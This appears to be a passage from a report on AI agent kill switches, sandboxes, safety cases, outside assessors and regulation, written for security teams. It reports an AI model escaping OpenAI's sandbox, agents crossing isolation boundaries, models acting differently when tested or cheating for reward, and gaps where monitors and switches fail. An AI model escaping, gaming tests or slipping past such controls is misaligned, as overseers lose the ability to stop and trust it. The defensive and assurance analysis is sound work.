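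| Switch | What works now | What the company still plans | Speed it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Room | Refuses model output to stopped research jobs | An immediate stop, and fail-closed cover for the remaining research jobs | 35 seconds at most |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | Blocks one agent at the model proxy after human review | – | "Instantly" |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Controls access to AI models | Coordinated containment across Falcon | "Quick" |

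The planned part would matter more to a SOC. In the example of the 40 accounts, cutting off the model leaves the program running, but a coordinated stop could also end the process, withdraw the credentials and block the network. CrowdStrike is well placed to build this because its software already runs on customers' laptops and servers and monitors their user accounts. This is a reason to expect the product to improve, but it doesn't show that the product already works this way.

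All the descriptions of speed come from the companies that built the switches. OpenAI's is the most useful because it includes a maximum time, the point from which that time is measured and a reason for the delay. A customer could test a claim of 35 seconds, but not "instantly" or "quick" unless the vendor defines them.

### Agents the switch doesn't reach

A switch at a model proxy affects only agents that use the proxy. An employee who installs an agent on a personal computer and pays for the model with a private account bypasses the switch. The agent in Yue's case ran on a computer that Yue had to reach in person, and a corporate proxy would help with such an agent only if the agent's requests passed through it.

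Registration therefore needs a rule that blocks unregistered agents, because otherwise the register will mostly list agents whose owners were careful enough to fill in the form. A company can block direct connections from its network to model providers, so that only the proxy can reach them, and its email and log systems can reject identities that aren't on the register. Control Room similarly fails closed, so a research job without permission gets no output.

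Even when every agent is registered, an analyst can't stop one without stopping all the others that share its identity. Microsoft's phishing agent can run under an employee's existing account, but disabling that account also locks out the employee, which gives staff a reason to hesitate during an incident.

Credentials that last for months are riskier than ordinary tokens. An agent, or a program it wrote, may have copied one to another machine, where it keeps working even after the agent has stopped or lost access to its model. Operators then have to revoke the credential itself and check what else has used it, which takes longer if another system, such as a payroll program, depends on it.

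### Stopping in the middle of a response

A kill switch that works as designed can also create a new problem by stopping an agent partway through a response. When a password is stolen, the agent usually resets it, ends open sessions and removes any mail-forwarding rules the intruder created. If an analyst stops the agent after the reset, the intruder may still be logged in. The case file shows a reset, so a busy colleague could easily conclude that the account is safe.

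The analyst has just decided not to trust the agent, so letting it finish isn't a good answer. Ordinary code in the harness can instead keep a list of the steps in each response, mark those that have succeeded and hand the unfinished list to a person when the agent stops. Agent-Lock already requires a way to undo every action it considers, so its records would be a good start. The analyst could then complete or reverse the response.

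The agent will have sent some requests before the switch takes effect. A request to shut down a server may already be in that server's queue, and neither Control Room nor MuleSoft's proxy can recall it. Systems that carry out drastic actions could wait a few seconds and check that the agent still has permission before acting. The wait would slightly slow every genuine response, so it suits a server shutdown better than an account lock that anyone can reverse.

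The larger cost is the loss of the agent's protection. With 20,000 alerts a day, spread evenly, and the 80% share that Microsoft gives for its triage agent, an agent handles

20,000 ÷ 24 × 0.8 ≈ 670 alerts an hour

so each hour without it leaves about 670 more alerts for people to examine. A night shift may not have enough staff to do that. An intruder who could get the agent stopped would benefit from the backlog.

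That could happen by accident. A detector that looks for injected text in a phishing agent's traffic may repeatedly flag the agent for doing its job. Analysts who quarantine the agent every time will often lose its protection, while those who get used to clearing the flags may miss an injection that worked. A detector for a security agent should give more weight to what the agent did after reading the text than to the text itself.

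Failing closed also has different consequences in a SOC. When Control Room breaks, OpenAI loses research time but can usually resume the jobs later. If a SOC's agents all stop when the switch breaks, the SOC loses part of its defence, possibly during an attack that caused the fault.

A better arrangement would separate the agent's permission to read from its permission to act. If the switch failed, the agent would lose the tools that change live systems but could still read alerts and pass them to people. Fixed rules, which Microsoft already recommends for the fastest decisions, could keep locking accounts in the clearest cases. An analyst who doubted an agent could also withdraw its response tools first and cut off the model only if that wasn't enough. None of the published product descriptions lists this as a standard setting, but a company could build it with separate credentials for reading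 and acting.

### Whether "kill switch" promises too much

The term "kill switch" comes from machinery, where the emergency stop on a saw cuts power to the motor and ends the danger within moments. A software agent affects other companies' servers, login systems and programs it has already started, and no single button controls all of these. Critics of the term can cite the products' own manuals. GDP Labs' "permanent kill switch" leaves old tokens working, and MuleSoft says that quarantine "stops the agent from acting", but the mechanism it describes stops the agent from using the model.

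The label "kill switch" can also obscure who has to act. Washington lawmakers have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a model shut down after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web. The order would go to a company, and how quickly it worked would depend on whether the company could find and stop every copy of the model.

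In the vendors' defence, staff handling an incident need one place to go, a short list of agents and an action they can reverse if they are wrong. MuleSoft's easy reversal probably matters more than its speed, because people act sooner when they can easily undo a mistake. Cutting off the model also stops an agent from using it to find new ways around the controls. The agents in July did most of their damage by trying one route after another.

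On balance the products are worth having, but the name "kill switch" is misleading, mainly because it encourages buyers to think the switch is enough. A team that believes one button ends the danger has little reason to shorten its tokens' lifetimes, list unfinished responses or arrange cover for the hours when the agent is off. Okta uses the same name but is unusually frank about how its switch works. It states on its support page that policy violations and strange behaviour don't trigger the switch, and that an administrator has to disable each part by hand.

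## Showing that the controls work: safety cases, outside assessors and standards

Most of the evidence about kill switches, sandboxes and action limits comes from the companies that built them. Assurance is evidence that lets others, such as customers or regulators, rely on a control. It takes four main forms.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design argument | Why the control should work | A false assumption, or a control that nobody switched on | Addington's proof about Tier-0 machines |
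| Test | How the control performed in chosen conditions | Conditions that nobody chose | AgentDojo's injected instructions |
| Record of operation | What happened in real use | Failures that nobody noticed | CrowdStrike's statement that no agent has escaped |
| Outside review | Whether people with less at stake agree | Anything the builder kept from them | The METR and Redwood Research review of OpenAI's rebuilt sandbox |

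A control that looks sound in a design argument can still fail in operation. OpenAI had monitors before the Hugging Face incident but wasn't running them on the model that escaped. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A list of the runs the monitors covered would have revealed the gap, which even an accurate description of the monitors would not have shown.

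A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for use in a particular context. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

Suppose a company wants to show that a phishing email can't make its agent disable an administrator's account. It might argue that the agent can change accounts only through one tool, that a program checks every call to that tool against a list of administrators, and that the list is complete. The agent's permissions support the first claim, a test on a protected dummy account supports the second, and a comparison with the staff directory supports the third. If somebody appoints a new administrator and forgets to update the list, the third claim is no longer true and the argument fails,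 even though the program still works.

Writing the steps down also shows how quickly doubts add up. If the company is 95% sure of each of the three steps, and the steps are independent, it can be only about 86% sure that all of them hold (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

### OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September 2026, while its most advanced training was still on hold after the failed automatic stop eight days earlier. They apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any such run on a frontier model.

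The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, goes through them item by item. The last column of the table is an inference about what a reviewer could examine under each heading.

| Area | What OpenAI asks for | What a reviewer could examine |
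|---|---|---|
| Technical: training | Checks for tasks and scoring that reward cheating, and for models that behave differently when they notice a test | Results of the checks, and the flawed tasks that staff repaired |
| Technical: sandbox | Several layers of protection, and continual attempts to break them | Weaknesses found and fixed, and tamper-proof records of what agents did |
| Technical: monitoring | Detection of a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and deadlines for answering urgent alerts | Detection rates and response times |
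| Operations | A dissent report, vetoes for senior leaders, and access for auditors | The report, the training team's reply and each leader's decision |
| Investigations | A search for the cause, prompt notice to affected outsiders, and public findings | The experiments, the original records and the published account |

The operational part sets out a sequence of reviews. After the training team has written its safety case, another staff member writes a "dissent report", looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

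The dissent report is a good idea because people making a case for their own project tend to look for supporting evidence. In July, a dissenter could have asked why the isolation of hacking agents depended on an internet-connected package service. But the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. 杨 (2026) also reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that research leaders are to be accountable for the runs they manage, including in their performance reviews. A research leader could therefore both be responsible for a run and help decide whether it is safe, which makes the other vetoes more important.

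As 卜 describes the alert rule, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert by the deadline. This rule would not have stopped the 20 September run, because somebody acknowledged that alert within minutes. OpenAI separately requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false, which comes closer to what is needed. A safety case should also include evidence that the stop works.

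For serious incidents, OpenAI wants researchers to find out how training produced the behaviour. They can remove one part of the training and check whether the behaviour disappears (ablation), or rerun the model from the same point many times and count how often it makes the same choice (resampling), much as Anthropic did in its replays. Staff can request the original records and samples from the misaligned model. According to 杨, OpenAI also wants to be able to trace everything that later used a misaligned model, so that it can remove the effects.

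### OpenAI's caveats about rigour

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. If a sandbox has held an older model for a year, that is only weak evidence that it will hold a newer one that is better at finding flaws.

OpenAI also calls the guidelines initial and expects them to change. In September it was still putting them into practice, so they are evidence of what the company intends to check, not evidence that a particular run was safe. The summary by 卜 gives no level of risk at which a leader must use the veto. Without such a level, two leaders could agree on all the facts and still reach opposite decisions.

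In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that established safety methods fit highly capable AI at all. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then specify the conditions in which the system will operate. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from attacks. July's agents crossed the boundary OpenAI had drawn and reached servers that no test plan included. Even so, anyone who writes a safety case must state where they think the boundary is, which gives other people something specific to challenge.

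### Reviews before staff use and release

In November, OpenAI extended its account to cover a model's full life cycle. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

Each review considers different risks. During research, a model might escape its sandbox, so OpenAI's system should now stop a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff use it and monitors it closely afterwards. Release adds the risk that customers will misuse the model, and a problem that is rare in testing may occur often once millions of people are using it.

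A review before release would have come too late to prevent the July incident, because the main model involved was still in research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes the same argument about outside testers in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, these testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the monitors cover every deployment. Testers who can only send prompts to the finished model can't check that.

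### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

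Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Independent evaluators examine this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR gets more access and broader publication rights than Anthropic's other evaluators.

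The arrangement goes further than an earlier form of review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That review started from a document Anthropic had written, while staff inside the company can look for evidence that such a document leaves out.

METR reports in its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so outsiders can learn that important evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning. The assessment covered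 how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not sandboxes or kill switches, but the same problem could arise in assessments of those controls.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which investigates how models behave) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Each has access within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. The programme also has procedures for disputes and conflicts of interest.

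Both pilots are narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and cheating for reward.

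OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and calls the assessors credible, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge.

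According to these descriptions, Anthropic gives METR broader access than OpenAI gives its assessors, but both companies have a say in what the public reads. An assessor's right to explain the limits of its work is therefore important, because it helps readers tell whether the assessor looked for a problem and found none or never had the chance to look. Apollo Research negotiated such a right with OpenAI, and METR had a similar one for its November assessment.

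Assessors have good reason to examine monitoring closely. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that, in a test Anthropic published, the company's monitoring missed half of the 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs recent detection rates for the model in question and another control for the attacks that monitoring misses. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

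### Standards and law for companies that use agents

Most of these reviews, and much of the new law, focus on AI developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both the act and the code concern developers of powerful models, and a retailer doesn't become a frontier developer by buying and using a triage agent.

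The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software security foundation OWASP published in December 2025, gives more direct advice to companies that build or run agents. It lists risks including hijacked goals, misused tools, abused credentials and rogue agents, and recommends voluntary defences against each. A vendor that claims to "cover" the list has told customers which risks it considered, but not how well its controls work.

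NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), also voluntary, recommends that organisations have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that don't behave as intended, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. US federal agencies must also apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to their systems. Private companies may use it by choice or because a contract requires it.

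NIST has been adapting this material to agents. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which select and adjust controls from the catalogue for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how to limit and monitor their access. Neither step created a legal duty for private companies.

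Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe-state requirement is relevant to security agents because an agent stopped halfway through a response could leave an account only half-secured, which isn't a safe state. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

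| Text | Stopping | Isolation | Human oversight | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Kill switches and revoked credentials | Sandboxes and limits on outbound traffic | Approval for high-impact actions | Nobody |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Ways to override or deactivate a system | No particular design | Defined processes and responsibilities | Nobody |
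| NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue | General incident response | Network boundaries and separated processes | General rules on access and accountability | US federal agencies |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | A stop button or similar procedure | Not covered | People able to understand and override the system | Providers of high-risk systems |

Most SOC agents probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. An agent that also monitors employees' behaviour to evaluate them could fall under the separate employment category. A company that builds its own agent may be both provider and user, and would then have both sets of duties.

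The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, so the current date needs checking.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer AI applications, and users to secure the systems they control. A company running a security agent on its own network would probably count as a user. The proposal isn't law, and OpenAI has an interest in how governments divide responsibility.

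### What transfers to a company running a vendor's agent

Long's idea of a system boundary helps explain why a company can't rely on a laboratory's safety case alone. The laboratory draws the boundary around its research cluster, but the vendor then adds a harness, tools and instructions, and the customer connects the agent to its own accounts, logs and email. If each party assures only its own part, nobody has shown that the whole system is safe.

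The harness a vendor builds around a model can matter as much as the model itself, so testing the model alone doesn't show what the finished product can do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned that such tests may miss the harness's effect and that a weaker model in a better harness could outperform a stronger one. She also said that assessing a complete agent remains expensive.

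Safety engineers may leave deliberate attacks out of an ordinary safety case. But an agent that handles phishing emails reads text from attackers every day, so its safety case has to treat hostile input as part of normal operation.

Other companies can reuse OpenAI's review methods more easily than its results. Before giving an agent permission to disable accounts, a company could ask one of its red team specialists to write a dissent report, which might take a few days. It could also keep tamper-proof records, decide who may veto the launch, and list the findings that would lead it to suspend the agent's permissions. These steps don't require access to the model's training.

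The company can also test many controls itself, using dummy accounts and a copy of its systems.

| Control | A test the company can run | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Action limit | Send a forbidden request directly to the program that checks tool calls | The program blocks the request and logs the reason |
| Human approval | Leave an approval request unanswered | The action never happens |
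| Sandbox | From inside, try to reach a harmless test address that isn't on the permitted list | The connection fails and staff receive an alert |
| Kill switch | Stop the agent halfway through a response | Changes cease within the promised time, and an analyst receives a list of unfinished steps |
| Fail-closed rule | Switch off the control | The agent loses its response tools |
| Alert triage | Replay past incidents with known outcomes | The agent escalates the real attacks |

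A kill-switch drill should measure the time from the analyst pressing the button to the last change to any dummy account, because a program that is already running can continue after the agent's last model call. One successful drill is little evidence that the switch is reliable. By the 3/*n* rule applied to CrowdStrike's sandbox, even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 15%.

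A test can also show what a product does when descriptions of it differ. Axios reports that MuleSoft's switch can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole account, while MuleSoft's documentation describes a rule that blocks an agent's identity and can't be set for a single session. A customer can start two sessions under one identity, try to stop one, and see whether the other continues.

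Tests of code give firmer evidence than tests of a model's judgement. A network rule blocks the same address whether or not the agent suspects a test, while a model may behave better when it recognises one. Apollo Research lists this awareness of being tested among the reasons testing a finished model isn't enough, and OpenAI, in its guidelines, asks staff to track it. A company should treat a good score on staged incidents with some caution, and keep comparing the agent's verdicts with those of analysts once the agent is handling real alerts.

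Customers can't inspect a model's training or the vendor's internal monitoring, so they have to ask the vendor. A useful answer would cover which model the vendor tested, how many runs it made, what failed and who checked the results. The contract could require the vendor to report incidents promptly and to give notice before it replaces the model. Customers could then repeat their tests on the new version before letting it change live systems.
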